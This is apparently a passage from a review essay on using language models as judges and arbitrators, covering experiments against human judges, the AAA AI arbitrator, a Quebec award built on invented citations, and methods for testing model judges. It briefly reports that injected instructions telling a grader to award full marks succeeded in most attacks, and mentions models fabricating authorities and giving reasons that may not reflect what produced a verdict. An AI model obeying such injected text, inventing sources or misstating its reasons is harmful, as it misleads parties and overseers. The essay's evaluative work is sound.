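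This seems to conflict with Arbel's finding that models share lay intuitions that textbooks reject, but the tasks were different. Arbel described an everyday event and asked for a rating, often telling the model to answer as an ordinary person. Posner and Saran supplied precedents and asked for a judicial decision. A model trained on both court opinions and ordinary conversation can imitate either. Arbel's models gave answers closer to the textbooks when the prompt didn't include a persona, so whoever writes the prompt may partly decide whose idea of reasonableness the model applies.

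### A car accident under a rule and a standard

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), directly compared a rule with a standard. They gave GPT-5 a case that Daniel Klerman, Spamann and their collaborators had designed for 61 federal judges. A driver giving a friend a lift has an accident, and the injured friend sues. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether a rule or a standard applied.

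The legal issue was which state's law to apply. The choice can matter a great deal, for example when only one of the states limits damages. American courts have two main ways to decide. The traditional rule applies the law of the place where the injury happened. The modern standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, so the judge must weigh facts such as where the parties live and where they met.

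GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of its decisions, under both the rule and the standard. The judges did so in 52% of theirs, or about 32 of the 61. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, as one would expect, but the difference was not statistically significant.

With two states to choose from, a coin toss would be right half the time. One explanation for the judges' result is that they were careless or out of practice, with no real parties in front of them and no clerks to help. The University of Chicago Law School reports that they sometimes made factual or legal errors. The correct answer may also have been less clear than the experimenters believed, at least under the standard. If about half of a group of federal judges reach the opposite result, a lawyer might reasonably hesitate to call that result wrong.

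A perfect score is possible only if the standard has a definite answer in the case being judged. In Hart's terms, the accident must have been in the standard's core, or the experimenters must have treated it as if it were. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 can weigh several factors and reach the conventional legal result without being distracted, but not how it would handle a case in the penumbra. All the versions were also variations on a single accident.

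The legal scholars Katz and Zamir provide broader evidence from six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions were far less noisy than people's, but people balanced what the law required against what seemed fair, and the models did not. These findings make it less likely that the earlier results came from one unusual case or one version of GPT.

Models that apply the law strictly can still disagree when it leaves a choice open. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, by Rizner, reports a study that asked models whether a client should break a contract. On identical facts, GPT-5 advised breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Rizner works for Filevine, a company that sells legal software.

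Both models gave highly consistent answers, and each model's answers fit one side of an old dispute about contracts. Some lawyers regard a contract as a promise that one ought to keep, while others, following Oliver Wendell Holmes, regard it as a choice between performing and paying damages. Giving advice differs from judging, and a court would usually award damages for the breach on either view. But how a judge applies a standard such as "good faith" can depend on which view the judge holds. A court that adopted one of these models might also adopt the view of contracts reflected in the model's answers.

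### When sympathy is part of the standard

By the measure used in these experiments, ignoring sympathy is an improvement, because the experimenters chose details that should have made no legal difference and counted any effect of those details as an error. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a columnist who thought the judges' behaviour showed their fallibility, their superior wisdom, or perhaps both. Posner and Saran similarly conclude that whether GPT-4o was the better judge may depend less on technical progress than on old disputes about what judges are for.

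Looking at what the law in question requires resolves part of the disagreement. Suppose someone takes 44 days to file a claim because a parent was dying. If the law sets a 30-day deadline with no exceptions, the reason for the delay is legally irrelevant, and a judge is right to ignore it. If the law requires filing "within a reasonable time", the reason may be the most important fact in the case, and a judge who ignores it is applying the standard badly.

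The two experiments with judges show that models can disregard facts that the law makes irrelevant, but they don't test whether models give enough weight to sympathetic facts that the law makes relevant. A defendant's likeable qualities have no bearing on whether a conviction agrees with precedent, and even the standard in the car accident case concerns connections to a state, not hardship. Katz and Zamir's finding that models did not balance law against fairness gives some reason to doubt that models would give relevant sympathetic facts enough weight.

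There is also a case for letting sympathy count when the law does not mention it, since judges who bend a rule in cases like that of Fuller's memorial truck may be correcting the rule's mistakes. But they may not bend it equally. Sympathy would work like an unwritten part of the law if every judge excused the same late claims, but it would be noise if one judge excused lateness caused by grief and another excused only lateness caused by illness. The war crimes experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because each judge decided only one version of the case.

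In a hypothetical example, a tribunal receives 100 late claims, 20 with good excuses and 80 with weak ones. Human judges accept 12 of the claims with good excuses and 16 of those with weak ones. A strict model rejects all 100.

| Reference answer | Errors by human judges | Errors by the strict model |
|---|---|---|
| No late claim is allowed | 28 | 0 |
| Late claims with a good excuse are allowed | 24 | 20 |

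The model makes fewer errors than the human judges under either reference, even though it ignores the second reference's exception for people with a good excuse. But under that reference, all 20 of its errors are against those people. They had a 60% chance of a favorable decision from the human judges and have no chance of one from the model.

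## Whether model judges entrench choices as the guidelines did

A tribunal that adopted the strict model would be more consistent but less flexible. Congress made a similar trade-off in 1984, when it limited judges' freedom to fit a sentence to the offender in order to make sentences more uniform. Supporters of model judges argue for the same trade-off, and add that a model's mistakes are easier to find and fix.

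### The argument for a model judge

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is unjust to treat like cases differently.
2. A model treats like cases more alike than a group of people does.
3. It is easier to find and correct one model's biases than those of many separate judges.
4. Public bodies should therefore use models to apply vague standards.

Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*, made the case for algorithms in a 2022 article, *Governing by Algorithm?*. The article is about programs that make statistical predictions, not language models. When many officials share a job, the outcome of a citizen's case depends partly on which official handles it. A program removes that element of chance because it gives the same answer to everyone with the same facts. It also doesn't use the mental shortcuts that mislead people.

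Sunstein often uses the example of bail. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on New York City cases to predict which defendants would miss their court dates if released. They estimated that following its predictions could have cut missed court dates by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42% without more missed dates. The judges had given too much weight to the current charge, so they treated some risky defendants with minor charges as safe and some safe defendants with serious charges as risky.

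A program can also learn discrimination from past decisions. Sunstein accepts this but argues, in work with Kleinberg and others, that programs make discrimination easier to prove. Anyone with access to a program can rerun a case thousands of times with only the defendant's race changed, which is impossible with a human judge. One correction to the program then applies to every later case. The program has to be better than a country's existing judges, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

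With language models, this argument extends to decisions that no formula could handle, because the models can read a whole file and apply a word like "reasonable". Researchers can check a bail prediction by seeing whether the released defendant comes to court, but nothing that happens after a trial shows whether a driver took reasonable care.

### Objections to the premises

Unequal treatment may be unjust, but ending it does not always help anyone. In the late claims example, the human judges rejected 8 of the 20 people with good excuses. The strict model treats all 20 alike by rejecting the other 12 too, which does not help the 8. So the case for using a model has to rest partly on its making fewer or smaller errors, not on equality alone.

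A defender could reply that uniform treatment gives all 20 people the same complaint, so they can campaign or sue together, whereas the scattered victims of noise may never learn that a different judge would have helped them. The cocaine ratio only partly supports this reply. Everyone could see the ratio and attack it, but Congress still took 24 years to lower it.

A model generally does treat like cases more alike, as long as the agency keeps the same model and prompt. But unlike the bail program, which read a fixed list of facts, a language model reads prose that the parties wrote, and can react to their phrasing or to which party comes first. Under the Guidelines, prosecutors gained influence because they helped decide which facts went into the table. Whoever prepares the file for a model judge is likely to gain influence in the same way.

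The claim about finding and correcting bias is the strongest premise. An auditor can submit thousands of invented files to a model, more than any human judge would agree to review. Correcting what the auditor finds is harder. In the rubric experiments, for example, telling models to ignore the order of the scores barely helped. Under a vague standard, people also have to agree that a leaning is an error before correcting it.

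Even someone who accepts all three premises can reject the conclusion. A tribunal could use a model to flag decisions that look inconsistent and have a second human judge review them, which would reduce noise without letting the model decide any cases. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects on principle in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, arguing that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted what a good human judge would decide, because the prediction would come from correlations between features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. Claimants who lose would be the most likely to object, because they would want a reason they could dispute and a correlation does not provide one.

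### Who made the choices and who can change them

The Guidelines fixed contested choices for every federal judge, and a widely used model could do the same for every tribunal that adopts it. Here is how the two compare:

| | The Guidelines | A model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the choices | Congress, and commissioners appointed by the president | The developer's staff, the people who rated its training answers, the writers of the training text, and the agency that wrote the prompt |
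| Public text | A manual | The prompt, if the agency publishes it, but no statement of what the training fixed |
| Reasons | The Commission explains its amendments, and judges explain unusual sentences | The model can write reasons, but they may not be what produced the verdict |
| Appeal | Either side, to a higher court | Whatever the agency allows |
| Power to amend | The Commission, unless Congress objects | The agency for the prompt, the developer for the model |
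| Timing of changes | Normally once a year, after public comment | Whenever the developer releases or withdraws a version |

The biggest difference is that the guidelines were public. Critics of the fraud guideline could find the loss table in the manual and argue about its numbers, while critics of a model first have to discover that it tends to give a particular number. As far as anyone knows, no one at the AI companies chose the models' typical answer of 90 days for immigrant detention, so no one had to defend it.

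Being able to test a model on invented cases makes up for some of this, but it is not an advantage over the Guidelines, since anyone with the manual could work out the range for an invented offender. Nobody could test a human judge that way. Testing therefore makes a model more like a published rule than a human judge is, though still less open than a rule people can read.

The Guidelines change slowly, so bad provisions such as the rule on methamphetamine purity have survived. A developer can change a model in days, but it can do so without telling the people whose cases depend on it. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that a judge may not sentence a defendant under a harsher edition of the Guidelines than the one in force at the time of the crime. No comparable general rule protects a claimant whose tribunal switches to a new model between the accident and the hearing.

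An agency could provide such protection itself by publishing its prompt, announcing changes in advance and continuing to decide older claims with the older version. This is easier with an open model, because the agency can keep a copy. With a commercial service, the developer may retire the version the agency promised to use.

### Ambiguity collapse

The commissioners turned the seriousness of a fraud into a dollar figure after public hearings and years of argument, whereas a model can settle a contested word in seconds. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one of several legitimate readings of a term, bypassing the deliberation through which people ordinarily settle its meaning.

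One of their examples comes from Iowa, where a law prohibited school library books that depicted "sex acts". In 2023 a school district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. The Bible is a borderline case under this wording, but a list of the model's yes-or-no answers doesn't show that it was borderline or why.

A hiring manager might ask a model which of several applicants is the most "qualified", a word that could refer to productivity, leadership or fitting in with a team. The model relies on some mixture of signs and confidently names a person, and the manager may take its answer as objective. In Judge Newsom's trampoline case, a chatbot's plain "yes" likewise skipped the competing definitions of landscaping. A judge would normally compare those definitions in a public opinion, which later courts could criticise or distinguish.

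People settle the meaning of vague words all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to single out models. Models are cheap to use and always available, so any leaning they have spreads widely. People may treat a colleague's view as something to think about but a model's polished answer as final. And institutions, unlike models, usually leave a record of who settled the question and how, which others can contest.

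The claim about how people treat the answers is the least certain of these, and the paper qualifies it with "perhaps". The paper also accepts that picking one reading is often harmless. For example, a landlord who asks how much notice to give a tenant usually wants a number. The objection is strongest when the answer binds someone who had no part in choosing it.

The paper also discusses an experiment by He and colleagues, who had several models apply the written principles Anthropic uses to train its own models. The models disagreed about what counted as benefiting humanity in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues wanted to refine such principles until the models agreed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement reflects real differences between reasonable moral views, and that unanimity might have been worse because it would have hidden the choice between them. Both groups could be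 partly right. Wording and order also cause models to disagree, so their disagreement doesn't prove that reasonable people would disagree.

One remedy they describe uses this inconsistency. A content-moderation system judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, it sends the post to the policy's writers, who can debate the case and may need to clarify the policy. The model still decides the easy cases.

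### Discretion that moves to the developer

In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) object to the hope that models will make legal interpretation objective. Their main target is textualism, the view that judges should apply the ordinary meaning of a law's words. In 2022, a federal judge in Florida struck down a rule requiring masks on public transport. The decision depended on whether "sanitation" meant cleaning something or keeping it clean, because the judge thought only the second meaning would cover masks. The judge chose the first because a search of a large collection of texts suggested it was more common. Other scholars ran their own analyses and reached the opposite conclusion.

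Pruss and Allen concede that interpretation might well become more consistent if every judge had to use the same model with the same prompt, instead of picking the method that suits them. But the subjective choices would move to the developers, who decide what the model learns from and how. Judges name the dictionary they use in their opinions, but they can't list the engineering decisions behind a chatbot's answer.

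Writing the prompt also involves choices. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried several ways of asking ChatGPT which objects count as vehicles, and chose one whose answers were close to those in a survey of people. Pruss and Allen complain that Engel and McAdams picked the right answer first and then engineered the question to produce it. That is a little unfair, since scientists routinely calibrate an instrument against a known answer before using it on new material. But this calibration treats the survey as the correct answer, and no experiment can show that a court ought to follow a survey.

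Pruss and Allen go further and say that a court shouldn't. Chief Justice Roberts once suggested in oral argument that the most useful way to settle such questions might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Pruss and Allen think a judge who simply adopted the poll's result, or a model's prediction of it, would be failing to do the job. They would accept a model as one flawed source on the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", but would never let it decide whether a parent with a baby stroller had broken the rule. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a definition that includes strollers more or less decides the parent's case.

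They are right that a model doesn't remove discretion, but moving it doesn't necessarily make things worse. The Florida judge chose between the two meanings knowing which side each would help. An engineer who adjusted a model two years earlier had never heard of the parties, so couldn't have made the choice to help or hurt either of them. The exception is a developer with a stake in the subject. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite reports that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on divisive political topics.

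### The same answer everywhere

When many institutions share a model, a person it rejects is shut out of all of them. Suppose an unusual applicant applies to ten firms, and each firm's recruiter has a 70% chance of rejecting her, independently of the others. The chance that all ten reject her is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If all ten firms instead use the same model with the same prompt, and it has a 70% chance of rejecting her, the chance that all ten reject her is 70%.

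A litigant can't usually take the same claim to ten courts, but other people with similar claims can go to different ones. For example, the federal appeals courts split over whether pointing a gun at a robbery victim "physically restrained" the victim, which was unfair to some robbers. For a first offender at level 17, the 2 extra levels for restraint raise the bottom of the sentencing range from 24 months to 30, so six months in prison could depend on where the robbery happened.

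The split was also useful because it showed that the phrase was unclear, which a single court's confident opinion would not have done. It gave later judges competing arguments to compare. A conflict between appeals courts is also one of the main reasons the Supreme Court agrees to hear a case. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in 1995 that a period of disagreement among lower courts could lead to a better informed and more lasting final decision.

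If all the appeals courts had asked the same model from the start, they might never have split. Their sentences would then have been uniform, with no disagreement to warn them that the answer was doubtful. Courts can also avoid answering too early, for example by deciding a case on narrow grounds or refusing to hear it until the dispute has matured. A model that must return a verdict can't do this unless the prompt allows it.

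This argument supports leaving a new question open long enough to learn something, but not permanent disagreement. A supreme court exists partly to end disagreement, and people serving the extra six months gain little from a good debate. Giving different courts different models would preserve some variety, but less than it seems to, because models from different companies share many of their errors.

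### A human to flip the coin

In a 2026 lecture described by the University of Chicago Law School, Eric Posner said of cases close enough to go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue ..." He also argued more broadly that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and that judges belong to a complicated court system that responds to social and political pressure. If a judge decides a close case badly, colleagues can criticize the decision and a higher court may reverse it.

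The person who loses the toss could reply that a fair coin matters more than having a human toss it. Sympathy swayed the human judges in the war crimes experiment, so their toss may not be fair. Many losers can't afford to appeal, and the people who argue about the decision afterwards will mostly be lawyers and professors. Judges also don't always publish their real reasons, as Posner's remarks about the "official story" of law imply. On this view, the loser should prefer a model tested for even odds, or an actual coin, to a human judge.

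American courts don't allow judges to decide cases by tossing a coin. In 2007 Virginia's supreme court removed a judge partly for tossing one to decide which parent would have a child for part of the Christmas holiday. Pruss and Allen point out that a coin toss would remove all of a judge's personal bias but would not satisfy the duty to decide what the law is.

Another weakness in the loser's reply is that a steady model's rulings aren't separate coin tosses. Suppose 200 similar claims are evenly balanced. Human judges would find for about 100 claimants. A model with a slight leaning towards defendants could find for none. Before anyone knows which way the model leans, each claimant has the same 50% chance under either system, but with the model all 200 win or lose together. A tribunal that wanted even odds would have to draw lots openly in each case.

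### An AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to a trial, in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider, opened an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes without live witnesses, according to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It has since added commercial disputes of the same kind.

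Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), each side uploads its arguments and evidence, and the AI summarises them. Both sides can correct the summaries. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator, whom the AI has picked from the association's list, can approve, edit or rewrite the draft before signing it. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for comments on the summaries.

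Under the rules, both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page says that a human arbitrator always decides the outcome. Both describe the formal steps accurately, but how much the human contributes depends on how often arbitrators change the AI's draft. The rules don't require the association to publish that figure. The parties can't estimate it themselves, because they never see the draft and they agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness in any later lawsuit.

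Like the Guidelines, the service is based on past decisions. The American Arbitration Association trained the first version on its own past construction awards, according to *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. So, like the sentencing commissioners' averages, it may carry over biases from past decisions. But the commissioners published their final table and said where they had departed from past practice.

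The rules in force when a party files a case apply until the case ends, but they don't guarantee that the software version will stay the same. The software had reached release 1.6 by December 2026. After the award, a party can ask the arbitrator to fix a clerical or arithmetical mistake, but not to reconsider the decision.

Consent makes up for much of this. Nobody has to use the service, whereas a federal defendant could not refuse the Guidelines. If the responding party refuses, the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator. The association was also cautious, saying in October 2025 that the AI was "not yet" suitable for complex or subjective cases. That would exclude many disputes about vague standards, but even a construction contract may require work of "reasonable" quality.

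The American Arbitration Association (2026) has also announced a simulator that uses the same reasoning as the system and gives one party an informal decision in a construction dispute. A builder could use it to find out early that a claim is hopeless, but might also be able to try several versions of the same argument and submit the one that does best. That would favor parties with more time and money to test their arguments.

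There is little evidence yet on results. As of March 2026, the AI arbitrator had not issued its first award, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association advertises resolutions that are 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, but it gave the same figures in October 2025, before the service opened, so they can't originally have come from real cases.

### An award with invented authorities

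In Quebec, two parties received an arbitration award apparently written by AI, though they had not agreed to the use of AI. A care home claimed about $1.2 million from a public health authority for beds it had kept available. The authority refused to pay in November 2021. The contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, and the care home's association sent it almost three years later. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

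The award relied on an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration, none of which existed. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court inferred that Jeanniot had delegated the decision and failed to check the result, and set the award aside. This seems to be the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

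The court set aside the award without finding that the outcome was wrong. The machine's answer may have been correct, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement in another contract. If Jeanniot had honestly misread the law, the award would have stood, because a judge can't set one aside merely for that kind of mistake. But the parties had chosen Jeanniot to decide, and they were entitled to Jeanniot's own judgment.

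Sheehan also gave the practical reason that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down the reasons for it. If a model writes the reasons, the judge may never find out. The AAA's procedure has the same problem, because the human arbitrator starts from a finished draft. But the parties there have agreed to the draft, so the argument about their choice of arbitrator would be much weaker.

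The Quebec Superior Court did not rule out AI as a drafting tool and said that minor use might not invalidate an award. It had no direct proof of what Jeanniot had done, and relied on the false citations. If the model had cited real cases, the parties might never have suspected anything. As models make fewer such mistakes, courts will need some other way to detect delegation.

The case also supports the argument for consistency. One side told the court that another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue. If that is right, a care home's chance of recovering a large sum under the same kind of agreement depended on which arbitrator the parties picked from a list of ten.

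### India's draft rules

On June 3, 2026, the Supreme Court of India published draft regulations on AI in courts. According to two arbitration lawyers in the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*, AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", and only the human decision-maker is accountable. A month later, the same court condemned two company law tribunals for relying on material fabricated by AI. It held that AI may only help with a decision, which must remain fully under human control.

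This would rule out a model that decides cases alone. It is less clear how it would apply to a judge who reads a model's draft, finds it convincing and signs it. The lawyers ask where assistance ends and adjudication begins, and note that the existing guidelines for arbitrators cover this only in general terms. Enforcement would be difficult too. Posner expects judges to rely on AI more and more, without always saying so.

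Summaries are the hardest case. In a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case, 66% of respondents supported using AI to summarise the parties' submissions, but under a vague standard the choice of facts can settle the outcome. If a summary leaves out that a tenant works nights, the judge may find 24 hours' notice reasonable. The AAA lets both sides correct the summaries for this reason, but it does not let them see the analysis in which the model then applies the standard to those facts.

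## Testing whether noise has fallen or bias has moved

The arbitration association's rules and India's draft regulations both rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. An agency can also test a model for mistakes on sample cases before using it. The test has to vary everything that might affect a verdict, because the agency can't measure the effect of a condition that never changes.

### Every case under every condition

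Suppose an agency takes 200 past claims about reasonable care. It writes four versions of the question and lists the parties in both orders. Three models then judge every claim three times under each combination of wording and order. This crossed design produces 200 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 14,400 verdicts. Five officials also decide each claim, which adds 1,000 human verdicts.

The human verdicts are the expensive part, but without them the agency doesn't know how much its officials disagree now, so it can't tell whether noise has fallen. The officials need to judge identical files, as the 50 judges in the Second Circuit study did, and to work alone. Nagl (2026) notes in *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal exam answers, that second graders agree more with the first grade if they have seen it.

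### Splitting up the variation

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, divides the variation in scores among its sources. Here is an invented example that is small enough to check by hand. Two models score a driver's fault from 0 to 100 in two cases, using two wordings of the question and running each prompt twice:

| | Model A, wording 1 | Model A, wording 2 | Model B, wording 1 | Model B, wording 2 | Average |
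|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 56, 58 | 40, 42 | 38, 40 | 22, 24 | 40 |
| Case 2 | 70, 72 | 54, 56 | 64, 66 | 48, 50 | 60 |

Model A averages 56 and Model B 44. Each is 6 points from the overall average of 50, so the variance due to the model is 6², or 36. The two wordings average 58 and 42, so the variance due to wording is 8², or 64. Model A scores 18 points above Model B in the first case and 6 above in the second. The average gap is 12, so in each case each model is 3 points from the score its overall harshness would imply, which adds a variance of 3², or 9. Repeated runs are 1 point either side of their average, so the variance between runs is 1.

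| Source | Variance | Share of unwanted variation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 64 | 58% |
| Model | 36 | 33% |
| Models' different reactions to the cases | 9 | 8% |
| Repeated runs | 1 | 1% |

The total is 110. It excludes the variance of 100 between the two cases, because a more careless driver should get a higher score.

If the agency adopts Model A with wording 1, variation on resubmission falls from 110 to 1. But if the officials' average scores are 40 and 60, this judge is 17 points too high in the first case and 11 in the second, so its mean squared error is (17² + 11²)/2 + 1, or 206. Picking a model and wording at random for each case would have given an error of 110, and Model B with wording 1 would have given 14. All four combinations are equally consistent on resubmission, so the agency could not have used a test of repetition to choose between them.

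The same data can also produce very different reliability figures. A common one, dependability, is the variance between cases divided by the sum of that variance and the unwanted variance. For Model A with wording 1, it is 49/(49 + 1), or 0.98. If differences between models and wordings count as unwanted, it is 100/(100 + 110), or 0.48. The first figure applies if the agency resubmits a file, and the second if another agency decides it with its own model and prompt.

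A real analysis needs more than two wordings, and it subtracts the part of each difference expected by chance. Researchers can then predict how much averaging would reduce the variance. In the example, averaging over four similar wordings would cut the wording variance from 64 to 16, while averaging over four runs would remove less than 1 point of variance.

### Twelve models and 977 essays

Sunkavalli (2026) carried out part of this design in *LLM Judges as Raters*, running each prompt three times with 12 models on 977 Brazilian practice essays scored from 0 to 1,000. Differences between essays accounted for the most variation, followed by differences in the models' average harshness, at 16.7% of the total. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on the same essays.

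Correlations alone would not have shown this gap, because correlation ignores a constant difference. Every model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. One or two runs were enough to make a model's score consistent, but averaging more runs did not bring it to human accuracy. As Sunkavalli notes, repetition makes a score more precise without removing its bias.

Rewording the scoring instructions hardly changed the ranking of models by harshness on essays in Portuguese, but changed it considerably on essays in English. So a correction for harshness that works with one prompt may fail with another.

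### Pairs of cases that differ in one fact

A crossed design reveals variation, but it can miss an error that all the models and wordings share. The agency can detect some of these shared biases by writing two versions of a file that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the claimant's name, and comparing the verdicts. It only needs to know that both versions deserve the same verdict, not which verdict is right.

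Suppose the verdict differs in 12 of 100 pairs. If each version gets the better verdict in 6 of the 12, the name adds noise. If one version gets it in 11, the name adds bias, since a fair coin would give a split this uneven only about 0.6% of the time. The agency should also resubmit identical files, because run-to-run variation may explain some of the 12 differences.

To test for insensitivity, the agency changes only a relevant fact, such as whether the driver saw the child. Chen and colleagues' judges of scientific claims would fail this half of the test because they ignored most of the relevant edits, as well as irrelevant ones.

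Nagl recommends deciding in advance how much each edit may change the score. In a law exam, removing the decisive reason from an answer must lower its mark. Padding the answer, citing an invented authority, or adding a sentence that tells the grader to award full marks must not raise it. In one study that Nagl cites, such instructions to the grader succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on average. A tribunal needs this test too, because the parties write much of the file.

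A judge that added three years to every sentence would pass all the paired tests. The pairs also depend on people agreeing about which facts are relevant, and that can depend on how the law is worded, as with the excuses for late claims.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

Researchers usually measure how often a model is right by comparing it with the majority verdict of a panel. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, explain how this can go wrong under "rating indeterminacy", their term for when one rater may consider several answers reasonable. This differs from disagreement between raters, since one careful person may think that both "negligent" and "not negligent" are defensible.

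Most studies use forced choice, which allows each rater only one answer. Guerdan and colleagues would instead ask raters to mark every answer they find reasonable, which they call a response set. Suppose 100 people judge a driver. Forty accept only "negligent", 20 accept only "not negligent" and 40 accept either, so 80 accept "negligent" and 60 accept "not negligent". If they must choose one answer, and the 40 who accept either give the driver the benefit of the doubt, "not negligent" wins by 60 to 40. A model that answers "negligent" is then marked wrong, even though more people accept that answer.

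Nobody can tell from the forced votes which verdicts each person would accept. The same 60–40 result would appear if 60 people accepted only "not negligent" and 40 accepted only "negligent". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how people choose, these response sets can be recovered only if the form has an option for every set. Adding an "either is reasonable" option would be enough here.

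When models and people are unsure between answers, they can lean toward different ones, and this affects which model an agency would select. In a test on toxic online comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first among eight models and Mistral Small second worst when raters had to pick a single answer (forced choice). When raters could pick every answer they found reasonable (response sets), Mistral Small came first and Claude did 30% worse.

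This reversal depends on an assumption, however. The original raters had given only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In a version of the analysis with five models, if that share was zero, Claude matched people's decisions on which comments to filter 61% of the time and Mistral Small matched them 6% of the time. If the share was 30%, Claude matched them 55% of the time and Mistral Small 84%. The scoring method can therefore reverse a ranking, but nobody measured the share that determines which model was better. An agency can avoid this problem by asking its own panel for response sets.

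German examination law similarly forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution wrong just because it differs from the expected one. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader on such solutions. But the review describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which three examiners disagreed because the grading rules did not cover a point. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores at or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible.

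Response sets can also hide bias. If both verdicts are defensible in 200 claims and the model finds for the defendant in all of them, it makes no errors by this measure. The agency should also publish the model's verdicts in those claims.

### A five-step check

After their tests of 21 model judges, Norman and colleagues proposed five steps that anyone should take before using one:

1. Report a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, and treat it as the main result.
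2. Run each comparison in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run each case at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These steps take little effort and would identify the worst judges in that study. But the imaginary tribunal that always lists the claimant first would pass the fifth step. Its position bias is only 0.06, so its flip rate of 20% is a better warning.

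None of the steps varies the wording of the question, and Norman and colleagues leave splitting the variance and studying changes over time to later work. The fourth step is also hard to follow for a vague standard, because there may be no set of correct answers to use outside the standard's core cases.

### Statistics that mostly describe the cases

Some reliability statistics from educational testing can be calculated without knowing the correct marks or repeating runs, which makes them appealing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) applies several of them to Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked artificial science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct marks were certain.

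One of the statistics, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the model's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same as the model, so the 0.52 doesn't show that the model judged poorly. In simulations where Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

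If one judge uses one prompt throughout, nothing about the judge varies, so no analysis can separate its errors from the variation between answers. An agency could make almost any model look reliable on a measure like KR-20 by choosing sample cases that differ greatly. Zhu recommends also calculating each statistic for the correct marks, and reporting errors in each direction. Haiku gave credit for 10.4% of the missing points and refused it for only 0.1% of those present, a clear bias towards leniency that KR-20 can't show.

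In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) vary the prompt by adding typos, line breaks and synonyms. They use item response theory, which estimates the underlying quality of each text separately from the cut-offs at which a judge moves from one score to the next. They compare a judge with people only if it passes two tests. A measure of its consistency must vary by less than 10% across the prompts, and at least 70% of the variance in its quality estimates must reflect real differences rather than estimation error.

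Checking consistency first makes sense, since an unstable judge may agree with people by luck. But Zhu objects that the 70% figure, like KR-20, depends partly on how varied the texts are. The edits are also much milder than the rewordings that reversed so many insurance verdicts. Choi and colleagues treat a complete rewording as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. That is reasonable for a researcher whose prompt is fixed, but an agency still has to choose a prompt, and its choice may affect the verdicts more than any typo would.

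### Replacing the model

An agency also has to repeat its tests when the model changes, because a newer or larger model is not automatically a better judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four sizes of Qwen 3 and four successive releases of MiniMax. Of their 18 comparisons between one model and the next in its series, only two showed an improvement that chance could not easily explain, and both were steps from the smallest Qwen model to the second smallest.

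The surrounding software can create bias as well. In one of their experiments, two models debated which of two answers was better. If the program could not read a model's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A and kept no log of how often this happened. A tribunal's software could favour claimants in the same way.

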